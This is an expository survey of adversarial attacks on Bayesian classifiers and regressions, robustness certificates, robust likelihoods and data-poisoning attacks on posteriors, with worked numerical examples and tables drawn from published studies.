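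In linear regression, an attack can change a prediction substantially while barely increasing its uncertainty. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, simulate a regression with slopes of $-1$ and 2, noise variance 1 and 700 training observations. For an input at distance $a$ from the origin, the predictive variance is about $1 + a^2/701$. Moving an input from distance 1 to 1.5 in the direction of the slopes changes the prediction by 1.1, more than the standard deviation of the noise, but raises the variance by less than 0.2%. Uncertainty about the regression is high only for inputs far from the training data, and a small perturbation can do damage without moving the input that far.

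### What the re-examination found

In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues examined the code behind four papers that had reported robustness, including those by Carbone and colleagues, Bortolussi and colleagues, and Smith and Gal. They found that errors had weakened the attacks in all four.

In every implementation, the attack software mistakenly applied a second softmax, the function that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities. A Bayesian network's output is already an average of softmax probabilities, so it needs no further conversion. If a network gives one digit a probability of 100% and the other nine 0%, a second softmax turns these into 23% and about 8.5% each. This distorts the loss that the attack relies on and makes the attack much weaker.

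Carbone and colleagues' code also averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, when it should have used the gradient of the loss of their averaged forecast. The difference matters when the networks disagree. If one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the average loss directs most of the attacker's effort at the second network, which is already wrong. The loss of the averaged forecast directs it at the first. Some raw scores were also so large that the computer rounded many gradients to zero. Numerical error, rather than the cancellation the theorem describes, may therefore have caused at least some of the vanishing gradients in the 2020 experiments.

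The cats-and-dogs test had two further problems. Some layers still adjusted to each batch of inputs, which could help the detector separate clean photographs from attacked ones. Faulty code had also erased most of the content of the noisy photographs used as a control, so they all looked alike. After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, uncertainty detected attacks no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty. In the fourth paper, which proposed a regularisation method, the code attacked a single randomly drawn network with badly chosen settings. Correcting this lowered accuracy under PGD from 11% to 4% at a budget of 0.16.

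For the digit networks of Carbone and colleagues, the corrected accuracy under PGD was 2.2% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.07% with variational inference, compared with reported values of 97.0% and 93.8%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the errors, because the reported values are for a budget of 0.1 and the new test used 0.3. But Blaas and Roberts also found low accuracy when they attacked variational networks on digits with a budget of 0.1. The best of these networks kept only 31% accuracy. Their networks were smaller and had only 5,000 training images, so this isn't an exact replication.

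Feng and colleagues found the same two errors in the attack code of Wicker and colleagues, who train the posterior against attacks: the second softmax and the averaged gradients. On FashionMNIST with an attack budget of 0.1, a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network had 40% accuracy under the faulty attack, but Feng and colleagues put the correct figure at around 6%.

### Corrected tests of accuracy and detection

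Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and three approximate methods: dropout, variational inference over the weights, and function-space variational inference, which compares distributions over the network's outputs instead of its weights. The table shows results for a small convolutional network with maximum-norm budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for FashionMNIST.

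| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Variational, weights | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Variational, functions | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

Every network did worse than random guessing, and the ordinary one did slightly better than the Bayesian ones. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network and a budget of 8/255, the three approximate methods kept 4.2% to 5.3% accuracy under PGD, and the ordinary network kept 4.7%. Under the weaker FGSM attack on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks kept 26% to 44%, compared with 24% for the ordinary network, so testing with FGSM alone would have made them seem more robust.

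Almost any network without a defence fails at such large budgets, so a modest difference could go undetected. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with smaller budgets. Accuracy varied considerably with the random seed and the training settings, but the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage. Feng and colleagues also cite a 2021 doctoral thesis by Blaas, which compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with ordinary training on both data sets and found no difference in robustness.

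The second and third tasks tested uncertainty. In the second, half the inputs were clean and half were attacked. In the third, half were ordinary test images and half came from a different data set, such as clothing for a network trained on digits. The attacker altered only the images from the other data set, to make them look familiar to the network. In both tasks, the defender rejects the most uncertain inputs first, and the score is her average accuracy on the rest as she rejects more. A perfect detector scores about 87.5%, random rejection about 50%, and a detector that rejects all the inputs it should keep before any others about 12.5%. The table gives the scores for the networks trained on digits.

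| Posterior | Attack on accuracy | Attack on accuracy and uncertainty | Foreign images, unaltered | Foreign images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2% | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| Dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| Variational, weights | 35.3% | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| Variational, functions | 38.8% | 17.5% | 84.1% | 15.5% |

All four methods recognised unaltered foreign images well, so their uncertainty is useful when there is no attack. Under attack, the approximate methods did much worse than random rejection. Even the attack designed only to reduce accuracy made them more certain about altered digits than about clean ones, because it pushed the inputs far into the region of a wrong label.

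Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's detection score on attacked digits was 60%, which is better than chance, although Feng and colleagues describe detection as a failure for every method. On FashionMNIST the score fell to 41%, so the advantage did not carry over. The result on digits may still mean that a more accurate posterior gives more useful warnings. This is hard to test at scale, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is so slow that Feng and colleagues could use it only on a network with about 100,000 parameters.

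Feng and colleagues accept the theorem for infinite networks and dispute only that it explains how finite ones behave. The finite networks are not robust when attacked correctly, so they must be too far from the infinite limit for the cancellation to protect them.

### Attacks on the whole predictive distribution

An attacker may want to change more than the predicted label. A winery might want a rating agency to predict a high score, and a saboteur might want a medical system to report that it is unsure about every patient. Arce and colleagues studied attackers who choose a target for the average prediction, or for the whole posterior predictive distribution, and then alter the input to bring the model's prediction as close as possible to that target.

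They first attacked Bayesian linear regressions on three public data sets, trying to raise each prediction to twice the average response. For California house prices, the typical distance from that target fell from 2.27 to 0.36 with a Euclidean budget of 0.2. For wine quality, it fell from 5.94 to 1.39 with a budget of 0.5. The wine result seems less alarming because it implies predicted scores above 10, while actual scores run from 3 to 8. A simple range check on the predictions would catch such an attack, though not one with a less extreme target.

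They also attacked a very small Bayesian neural network that predicts wine quality. For one wine, the predicted chance of a score above 7.5 was almost zero. An attack with a budget of 0.7 raised it to more than 90%. The attack was also meant to increase the forecast's variance, and it partly did. A buyer who looked at both the average and the spread would have seen a less certain forecast that still strongly favoured an excellent wine.

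Keeping the network secret gave little protection. In another test on the same wine data, the attacker tried to raise a wine's expected market value from about 1.4 to 3. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker who knew the data but not the network's architecture came about as close as one who knew everything. An attacker with only a third of the training data missed the target by 0.73. One who knew only the seven least informative of the eleven measurements achieved little, missing by 1.36. Protecting the most informative measurements from tampering may therefore help more than hiding the model.

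Arce and colleagues attacked the entropy that a defender would use to recognise unfamiliar images. They trained a network on MNIST digits and used letters from the notMNIST set as the unfamiliar images. Without an attack, the letters had clearly higher entropy. An attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, half of what it takes to turn one pixel from black to white, raised the entropy of the digits so much that entropy became nearly useless for telling the two apart. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but an attack with the same budget almost removed the difference. The network had only two layers of ten units, so these numbers may not apply to larger ones. Together with the results of Feng and colleagues on larger networks, they show that rejecting uncertain inputs gives an attacker two new options, getting bad inputs accepted or getting good ones rejected.

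### Does the prior over the weights matter?

All these networks started from a particular prior, and a different one might give a more robust posterior. Blaas and Roberts looked for an answer in Lipschitz constants. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for all pairs of inputs, so $L$ limits how much a small change in the input can alter the output. If a network gives one label a probability of 0.8 and the next 0.2, and each probability can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the attacker must move the input by at least 0.15 to make them equal.

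For a neural network, the product of the norms of all its weight matrices is a valid $L$, as long as the activation functions do not amplify changes. A prior with a small variance favours small weights, which reduce this product. Blaas and Roberts argue that with variational inference the posterior also favours small weights, because the KL term penalises large weights more heavily when the prior variance is small. A narrow prior should therefore make the network harder to attack, but one that is too narrow will prevent it from fitting the data.

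They tested this on a small network with three hidden layers, trained on 5,000 images. Every weight had an independent normal prior with mean zero and the same variance. For each network, they ran three versions of PGD with a maximum-norm budget of 0.1 and reported the result of the strongest. The table gives averages over five random seeds on MNIST. They estimated the Lipschitz constants of the network's raw scores from the test images.

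| Prior variance | Clean accuracy | Lipschitz constant, prior | Lipschitz constant, posterior | Attacked loss | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 23.6% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 126 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 30.9% |
| 10 | 93.3% | 13,417 | 32.6 | 18.5 | 20.5% |

At a variance of 0.01, the network ignores its input and always makes the same prediction, so attacks can't change its output, but it is useless as a classifier. Among the three useful networks, loss under attack falls as the prior narrows, but accuracy on attacked digits is highest at the middle variance. Even the lowest loss under attack among the three, 3.6, is worse than the 2.3 of a uniform guess.

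The table also shows that training removes much of the prior's influence. The network has four weight matrices, so raising the prior variance tenfold should multiply the product of their norms by about $\sqrt{10}^{\,4} = 100$. Before training, the Lipschitz constant rises by a factor of 100 to 140 with each tenfold increase. After training, it only doubles from the first useful network to the second, and roughly quadruples from the second to the third.

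On FashionMNIST there was no clear benefit. For variances of 0.1, 1 and 10, the loss under attack was 6.9, 19.0 and 17.5, and the accuracy under attack was 6.2%, 8.3% and 8.8%. The network that always made the same prediction also scored 8.8%. With 1,000 test images, much of the difference between the accuracies could be due to chance.

One explanation is that the prior also changes the margin, the gap between the top label's score and the next one's. Suppose a narrower prior halves all the raw scores. The Lipschitz constant halves, but so does every margin, so each input, clean or attacked, keeps the same label and accuracy under attack doesn't change. The loss still improves because the network is less confident in its errors. With two labels, halving a wrong label's margin from 6 to 3 cuts the loss from 6.0 to 3.0.

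Blaas and Roberts doubt that margins are the explanation, because the loss under attack mostly rises with the Lipschitz constant. The halving example suggests that their doubt is misplaced, since the example produces the same pattern with no change in accuracy. It also explains why a narrower prior can help more in regression than in classification, as it did for Sabanayagam and colleagues on the Abalone data. Regression is judged by the size of its errors, so a smaller response to the attack directly improves the result, whereas a classifier benefits only if its response shrinks by more than its margins do.

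Approximate inference might also explain the result, because the exact posterior may depend on the prior differently than the variational one does. The attacks may also have been closer to the true worst case for some variances than for others, which would distort the comparison of accuracies. Blaas and Roberts call for tests with exact verification and with other kinds of priors, including priors placed directly on functions. Feng and colleagues varied the prior variance along with other training settings, and the choice made a visible difference only at small budgets. At the standard budgets, the network was about equally vulnerable under every setting they tried.

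## What can be guaranteed about a posterior under attack?

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a stronger one may succeed. When Feng and colleagues corrected the attacks in earlier papers, much of the reported robustness of Bayesian networks disappeared. A certificate is stronger evidence, because it proves that no perturbation within the budget can cause a particular failure. For a Bayesian model, a certificate can apply to either the individual networks in the posterior or their averaged prediction.

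### Individual networks and their average

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define a guarantee for each case. Let $T$ be the set of inputs the attacker can produce from $x$. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability of drawing a network that is right on all of $T$:

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Pr_{\theta \mid D}\big(\text{network } \theta \text{ gives a safe output for every } x' \in T\big).$$

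Decision robustness means that the decision based on the averaged forecast is right on all of $T$.

A model can have either property without the other. Suppose there are two labels, two equally likely networks and two permitted perturbations. The first network gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 under one perturbation and 0.9 under the other, and the second network does the reverse. Each network fails under one of the perturbations, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero. But the networks' average probability for the correct label is 0.65 under both perturbations, so the averaged prediction is safe.

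Now suppose that 90% of the posterior gives the correct label a probability of 0.52 whatever the attacker does, and that the attacker can push the probability under the other 10% down to 0.1. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 90%, but the average probability can fall to $0.9 \times 0.52 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.478$, which makes the prediction wrong.

A high $P_{\text{safe}}$ protects the averaged forecast only if the safe networks are also confident. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, show that if every safe network gives the correct label at least probability $a$, the average probability of that label is at least $a P_{\text{safe}}$. With $a = 0.6$ and $P_{\text{safe}} = 0.9$, this bound is 0.54, which is enough to guarantee the correct decision when there are two labels. Most Bayesian defenders act on the averaged forecast, so they need decision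 robustness.

### Checking a sample of networks

Once the defender has drawn a set of weights from the posterior, she has an ordinary network, and she can use existing software to check whether it is safe on all of $T$. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, treat each check as a coin toss whose probability of success is $P_{\text{safe}}$. The share of safe networks in the sample estimates that probability. To keep the chance of an error larger than $t$ below $\gamma$, a standard bound requires

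$$n > \frac{1}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

draws. Cardelli and colleagues set both $t$ and $\gamma$ to 0.075, which gives 292 draws. They stop earlier if the share is clearly near 0 or 1, where 171 to 181 draws are enough. An error limit ten times smaller would require a hundred times as many draws.

The number of draws doesn't depend on the size of the network, but the computation needed for each check does. Cardelli and colleagues ran a full verification only on a network with 512 hidden units that distinguishes ones from sevens, and even there they let the attacker change only one small marked feature in each of two images. As they varied how much the attacker could change the feature and how much change in the output they would tolerate, the estimated safety changed smoothly for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference. With dropout it jumped from almost 1 to almost 0, so the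 dropout networks evidently behaved almost identically.

The experiments on all ten digits, and on a traffic-sign network with about 4.3 million weights, used FGSM and PGD instead of the verifier. This gives up the guarantee against unknown attacks. An attack can miss a damaging perturbation, so the share of networks that survive it can be higher than the share that are safe.

### Carrying intervals through the layers

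Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues avoid sampling error by checking whole boxes of weights. They draw one set of weights from the posterior and form a box by placing an interval around each weight. They then compute a range that must contain the network's output for every permitted input and every set of weights in the box.

The calculation proceeds layer by layer. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight between $-1$ and 2, their product lies between $-0.6$ and 1.2, the smallest and largest of the four products of endpoints. Adding such ranges gives the range of a unit's total input, and applying the activation function to both ends gives the range of its output. If the final range contains only safe outputs, every network in the box is safe. The posterior probabilities of non-overlapping safe boxes $H_i$ then add up to a lower bound:

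$$P_{\text{safe}} \ge \sum_i P(H_i).$$

The ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input between $-0.1$ and 0.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from $-0.2$ to 0.2. A box can therefore fail the check even though all its networks are safe. Linear bounds reduce this problem by expressing each unit's limits as linear functions of the input. For aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 512 hidden units, Wicker and colleagues used intervals to certify that a network drawn from the posterior would advise descending throughout a chosen set of situations with probability at least 97.4%. Linear bounds raised this figure to 98.0% but took about five times as long.

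For decision robustness, Wicker, Patane and colleagues find the lowest probability of the correct label in each box $J_i$ and average these minima:

$$\sum_i P(J_i)\,\min_{x' \in T,\;\theta \in J_i} p(y \mid x', \theta).$$

Any part of the posterior outside the boxes counts as zero, so if the boxes cover 95% of the posterior and every minimum is at least 0.7, the averaged probability is at least 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665.

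This bound lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each box, which a real attacker cannot do. In the example with two networks, both minima are 0.4, so the bound is 0.4 and the method cannot certify the prediction, even though its true worst case is 0.65. The certificates therefore leave out any protection that comes from networks failing under different perturbations, and that protection is the main reason to expect averaging to help.

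### Certified results

The table gives certificates for image classifiers, all with maximum-norm budgets. The 2021 results come from the paper by Wicker and colleagues that introduced the robust likelihood.

| Year | Data | Network | Budget | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | MNIST, 100 images | Two layers of 256 units | 0.001 | $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 90% for more than half the images |
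| 2021 | MNIST | One layer of 512 units | 0.1 | Averaged prediction correct and safe for about 75% of images |
| 2021 | FashionMNIST | One layer of 512 units | 0.1 | The same, for up to 73% |
| 2021 | CIFAR-10 | Two convolutional layers and 512 units | 1/255 | The same, for about 50% |
| 2023 | One speed-limit sign, two classes | Convolutional, 471,000 weights | 2/255 | Correct label has averaged probability of at least 0.81 |

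The 2020 budget is too small to matter in practice. Ordinary image files have 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so an attacker limited to 0.001 could not change any pixel by even one level.

The size of the weight space helps explain why the budget had to be so small. A weight vector lies inside a box only if every one of its weights falls within that weight's interval. With about 270,000 independent normal weights, a single box must extend about five standard deviations either side of the mean to hold 90% of the posterior. With weight intervals this wide, only a little uncertainty about the input can be allowed.

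The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of the 2023 results. Wicker and colleagues divided the inputs of another collision-avoidance system into 1.8 million regions. They reported that $P_{\text{safe}}$ exceeded 98% in 74% of these regions and was below 5% in about 20%. They report using five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations around a draw. A normally distributed weight is within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean 98.8% of the time, so for 1,000 weights a box holds at most about four millionths of the posterior. Each of their networks has more than 1,000 weights, so five such boxes cannot hold 98% of the posterior. Either the boxes were wider than stated or the calculation differed from the published formula.

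The 2021 certificates avoid this difficulty because they apply to a fixed list of networks drawn from the posterior. Each network has exact weights, so only the input needs an interval. If the defender makes her predictions with that list, the certificate covers exactly the model she deploys, even if the list is a poor approximation of the true posterior. But it doesn't support claims about exact Bayesian inference or cover perturbations larger than the budget.

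Training on interval bounds produced the 75% certified accuracy on MNIST. With the ordinary likelihood, or with PGD during training, certified accuracy was 0% for every method of approximating the posterior. So the posterior was not enough to make the networks certifiable without a worst-case assumption about the attack. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was comparable to the best results for non-Bayesian networks at the time, which also suggests that the posterior added little.

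A certified accuracy of 0% means that the bounds could not prove any prediction safe, but an attacker may still be unable to change some of them. The 75% figure doesn't depend on any attack, so the errors that Feng and colleagues found in the PGD tests of these networks don't affect it.

Certificates can also cover uncertainty. Wicker, Patane and colleagues proved that, for a meaningless traffic sign, no change within a budget of 2/255 could raise either class's averaged probability to 0.75. A defender who acts only on forecasts above that level would reject every such altered version of the sign, so the attacks that made unfamiliar images look familiar would fail here within that budget.

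### Gaussian processes

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) computes, to any chosen precision, the lowest and highest values that a Gaussian-process classifier's averaged probability for a class reaches in $T$. At each input $x$, the model's underlying score has a normal distribution with mean $m(x)$ and variance $v(x)$. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the normal distribution function $\Phi$, the averaged probability is $\Phi\big(m(x)/\sqrt{1+v(x)}\big)$.

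Suppose the defender can show that $m$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 throughout $T$, and $v$ between 0.5 and 1. The averaged probability is then at least $\Phi(0.8/\sqrt2)$, or 0.714, everywhere in $T$. She also tries one input in $T$ and finds $m = 0.85$ and $v = 0.6$, which gives a probability of 0.749. The true minimum is therefore between 0.714 and 0.749. If this isn't precise enough, she splits $T$ into smaller regions, where the limits on $m$ and $v$ are tighter, and continues with the region that has the lowest bound. Blaas and colleagues prove that this procedure, called branch and bound, reaches any chosen precision in finitely many steps. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) also covers regression.

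Unlike the interval method for networks, this calculation applies a single perturbation to the whole posterior, so it accounts for averaging across the posterior. It takes finitely many steps, but there may still be too many to compute. For example, halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would create $2^{784}$ regions. Blaas and colleagues tested a two-dimensional problem, a spam data set and selected features of digit images.

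The certificates apply to a normal approximation of the posterior, because the exact posterior of a Gaussian-process classifier isn't normal. On all three data sets, approximating the posterior with expectation propagation, which is usually more accurate, gave more robust classifiers than using the simpler Laplace approximation.

### The radius from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, in its vote-counting form, gives a certificate without a posterior over the weights. If the most common answer has probability $p > 1/2$ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

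$$s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it. For $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier whose boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the perturbation. Moving the input a distance $r$ towards that surface lowers the probability from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/s)$, which reaches one half when $r$ equals the certified radius. The probability cannot fall faster for any other classifier with the same $p$.

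In practice, the defender has to estimate $p$. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, she can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993. This limits the radius to about 1.23, even if the true $p$ is higher.

The method scales to large networks because it only requires running them. But a Euclidean radius of 0.64 covers a shift of only 0.023 in every pixel of a 784-pixel image, compared with 0.1 for the interval certificates on MNIST. The defender models the attack as Gaussian noise, but the resulting certificate holds even if the attacker never uses such noise.

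### What PAC-Bayes bounds add

The certificates so far concern particular inputs. PAC-Bayes bounds instead limit a model's average loss on new data from the same source as the training data. Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected loss on a new case and $r(\theta)$ the average loss on $n$ training examples. For a prior $\pi$ that the defender chose before seeing the data, a typical bound holds with probability at least $1-\beta$ for every distribution $\rho$ over the parameters:

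$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[R(\theta)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[r(\theta)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\beta)}{n} + \psi,$$

where $\psi$ allows for how much the loss varies.

The bound depends on the prior through its distance from $\rho$, so a poor prior weakens the bound without making it false. Suppose the prior for one parameter has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and $\rho$ is normal with standard deviation 0.05. The KL term is 0.8 if $\rho$ has mean 0.1 and 4.8 if it has mean 0.3. With 1,000 examples, these add 0.0008 and 0.0048 to the bound.

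In 2021, Viallard and colleagues used PAC-Bayes to bound the average risk of a weighted vote of classifiers under adversarial perturbations drawn from a distribution. Sabanayagam and colleagues instead consider the worst perturbation of each example, for linear regression with the robust posterior $q_\epsilon$. They claim the first rigorous PAC-Bayes bounds for adversarial robustness, but given the 2021 work, this can be true only in a narrower sense.

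### The 2025 bound for linear regression

Let $\tau^2$ be the prior variance of each of $d$ parameters, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $\theta^*$ the true parameter vector. Let $R_\epsilon$ be the expected attacked squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$. When the attacker has the same budget in training and testing, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_\epsilon}[R_\epsilon(\theta)] \le \frac{\ln\det U_d}{2n} + \frac{k}{n\sigma^2}\,y^\top U_n^{-1}y + \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{n} + \frac{s_0^2}{2(1-c)},$$

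with $k = 1 + 2n\epsilon^2\tau^2/\sigma^2$, $U_d = kI + (2\tau^2/\sigma^2)X^\top X$ and $U_n = kI + (2\tau^2/\sigma^2)XX^\top$. The published theorem divides by $k$ in the second term, but integrating over the prior gives a multiplication, so this is probably a misprint.

The first term is a charge for complexity, which grows with the number of directions in which the data determine the parameters. The second measures how badly a ridge regression fits the training data, with a penalty that increases with the attack budget. The third is the price of confidence, about 0.003 for $\beta = 0.05$ and 1,000 examples. The last allows for variation in the loss, through

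$$c = \frac{2\tau^2(\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 + \epsilon^2)}{\sigma^2}, \qquad s_0^2 = 2\Big[c(d-1) + 1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2\,\|\theta^*\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big].$$

The bound requires $c < 1$, or

$$\tau^2 < \frac{\sigma^2}{2(\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 + \epsilon^2)}.$$

The proof requires this condition because it averages the exponential of the expected loss over the prior. The loss grows with the square of the parameters, so a wide prior would make that average infinite.

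The simulation by Sabanayagam and colleagues has five features, a noise variance of $1/9$ and $\|\theta^*\|^2 = 0.5$. If each feature has variance 1 and the budget is 0.1, the prior variance must be below 0.011 (a standard deviation of about 0.105). But a typical true parameter has size 0.32, which is three prior standard deviations from zero. The theorem therefore requires a prior under which the true parameters are very unlikely. It also rules out the prior variance of $1/d$ used in their main tests on real data, unless the noise variance exceeds 2, but they had scaled $y$ to a total variance of 1.

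More seriously, the last term does not shrink as $n$ grows. With their prior variance of 0.01, it is about 276 in this example, while the true parameters have a loss of 0.69 under attack. Narrowing the prior helps, but the term never falls below 23.5. Always predicting zero, which no attack can affect, gives a loss of only 2.75.

The same is true for any data that meet the theorem's assumptions. If $A = \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2\|\theta^*\|^2/\sigma^2$, the last term is at least $1 + A$, whereas a model that ignores its inputs and always predicts zero has a loss of at most $(1+A)/2$. The certified bound is therefore always at least twice that model's loss. To compute the certificate, the defender also needs an upper limit on the length of $\theta^*$, which she doesn't know.

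## What happens when the training data are corrupted or the prior is wrong?

The certificates in the previous section cover inputs that an attacker alters at prediction time, and they rely on the defender having learned from clean data. If the attacker alters the training data instead, the posterior may be wrong. A badly chosen prior can also make the posterior wrong, even without an attacker. The defender can guard against both problems, but guarding against a wrong prior can make her more vulnerable to corrupted data.

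### One planted reading

Suppose the defender estimates $\theta$ from ten readings with normal errors of variance 1. Nine readings are 0, and an attacker has set the tenth to 20. With a flat prior, her posterior has mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.32, so she is almost certain that $\theta$ is not 0. A standard normal prior lowers the mean only to $20/11$, or 1.82.

She would need a prior with a standard deviation of about 0.03 to bring the estimate down to 0.02, but with that prior, ten genuine readings of 2 would also give 0.02. As in the earlier regression with two observations, the readings affect the estimate only through their average, which is 2 in both cases, so no prior over $\theta$ lets her distinguish one planted reading from a real effect.

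A different likelihood can. Let the errors follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density is proportional to $(1 + r^2/3)^{-2}$ for a residual $r = x - \theta$. This amounts to a belief that an occasional reading may be far off. The slope of the log-density measures how strongly a reading pulls on the estimate. It is $r$ for normal errors and

$$\frac{4r}{3+r^2}$$

for the t distribution. At $\theta = 0$, the planted reading therefore has a pull of 20 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. With a flat prior, the posterior mean is now 0.018, whereas ten readings of 2 still give 2. The attacker does the most damage by planting his reading near 1.8, but even that moves the posterior mean by only about 0.1.

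The protection ends when the attacker controls a majority of the readings. If he plants ten readings at 20 next to the nine genuine ones, the posterior concentrates near 20. The t likelihood is also less precise when all the errors are normal, giving an estimate whose variance is about 11% higher than the sample mean's in large samples.

### Two altered updates

The density-power posterior keeps the normal model but changes how each reading counts. In place of $\log p(x_i \mid \theta)$, the defender uses

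$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,p(x_i \mid \theta)^\beta - \frac{1}{1+\beta}\int p(t \mid \theta)^{1+\beta}\,dt,$$

which approaches the log-likelihood, up to a constant, as $\beta$ goes to 0. For a normal mean with known variance, the integral does not depend on $\theta$, and the pull of a reading is $r\,p(x_i \mid \theta)^\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, this multiplies the pull of the planted reading by roughly $e^{-100}$, so with a standard normal prior the posterior mean is 0 to many decimal places. The defender can't use a flat prior here. A reading can lower the new score only by a limited amount, so the posterior density would not fall to zero for extreme values of $\theta$, and its total probability would be infinite.

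On clean normal data, the density-power estimate has a large-sample variance

$$\Big(1+\frac{\beta^2}{1+2\beta}\Big)^{3/2}$$

times that of the sample mean, which is 6% more for $\beta = 0.25$ and 19% more for $\beta = 0.5$. The posterior also overstates the uncertainty. For $\beta = 0.5$ and $n$ clean readings, its variance is about $2.9/n$, while the estimate's actual variance is about $1.2/n$. A defender who wants accurate intervals therefore has to rescale it.

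Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, start from the idea that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that do follow the model. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the ideal data being *close* to the recorded data instead of equal to them. If closeness means relative entropy, and the allowed distance has an exponential prior with mean $1/\alpha$, the result is approximately

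$$\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i \mid \theta)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{1}{1+n/\alpha}.$$

The defender treats $n$ observations as if they were $n\zeta$ observations, a number that never exceeds $\alpha$.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with an experiment that tests whether a success rate is exactly one half. They expect corruption to shift the observed rate by about 0.02, which leads to $\alpha = 1{,}250$. Suppose that 51% of 100,000 trials succeed and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. The probability that the rate is one half is about one in two million under the ordinary posterior, compared with 96% under the coarsened posterior. If 56% succeed, the coarsened probability is only 0.4%, so the method still detects a departure well beyond the expected corruption.

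This approximation does little against the planted reading. With ten readings, $\alpha = 10$ and a flat prior, the posterior mean is still 2.0 and only the variance doubles, because the power reduces the influence of every reading equally. Miller and Dunson also allow other measures of closeness, and prove that in large samples the coarsened posterior is stable under any change to the data distribution that is small by the chosen measure. A single reading in ten, however extreme, can shift the observed cumulative distribution by at most 0.1. A measure based on that distribution would therefore limit the reading's effect, but the defender would lose the convenient formula.

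| Update | Posterior mean with the planted reading | Cost on clean normal data |
|---|---|---|
| Normal likelihood, flat prior | 2.00 | None |
| Normal likelihood, standard normal prior | 1.82 | Shrinks every estimate by $1/11$ |
| Student t likelihood, flat prior | 0.02 | Variance 11% higher |
| Density-power with $\beta=0.5$, standard normal prior | 0.00 | Variance 19% higher, plus the prior's shrinkage |
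| Coarsened with $\alpha=10$, flat prior | 2.00 | Posterior variance doubled |

Coarsening loses more precision as the sample grows, because the posterior never becomes more precise than $\alpha$ observations allow. Miller and Dunson simulated a regression with 10,000 observations in which the true relationship was slightly curved, then fitted a straight line. The ordinary 95% intervals were far from the true values for three of the six coefficients, while the coarsened intervals contained all six true values. But with $\alpha = 50$ the interval for the main coefficient was much wider than necessary, and Miller and Dunson had used their knowledge of the true curve to choose $\alpha$.

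### Poisoning a posterior

*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) studies an attacker who can only delete genuine records or add copies of them, up to a fixed number of changes. The attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood, and wants to bring the posterior close to a chosen target distribution. The defender does not suspect an attack.

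One test used data from a microcredit trial with 16,560 Mexican businesses. On the original data, the average effect on profit had a posterior mean of $-4.71$, and its 95% interval just included zero. After 20 changes to the data, equivalent to 0.12% of the records, the mean was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who relied on that interval would conclude that microcredit raises profits.

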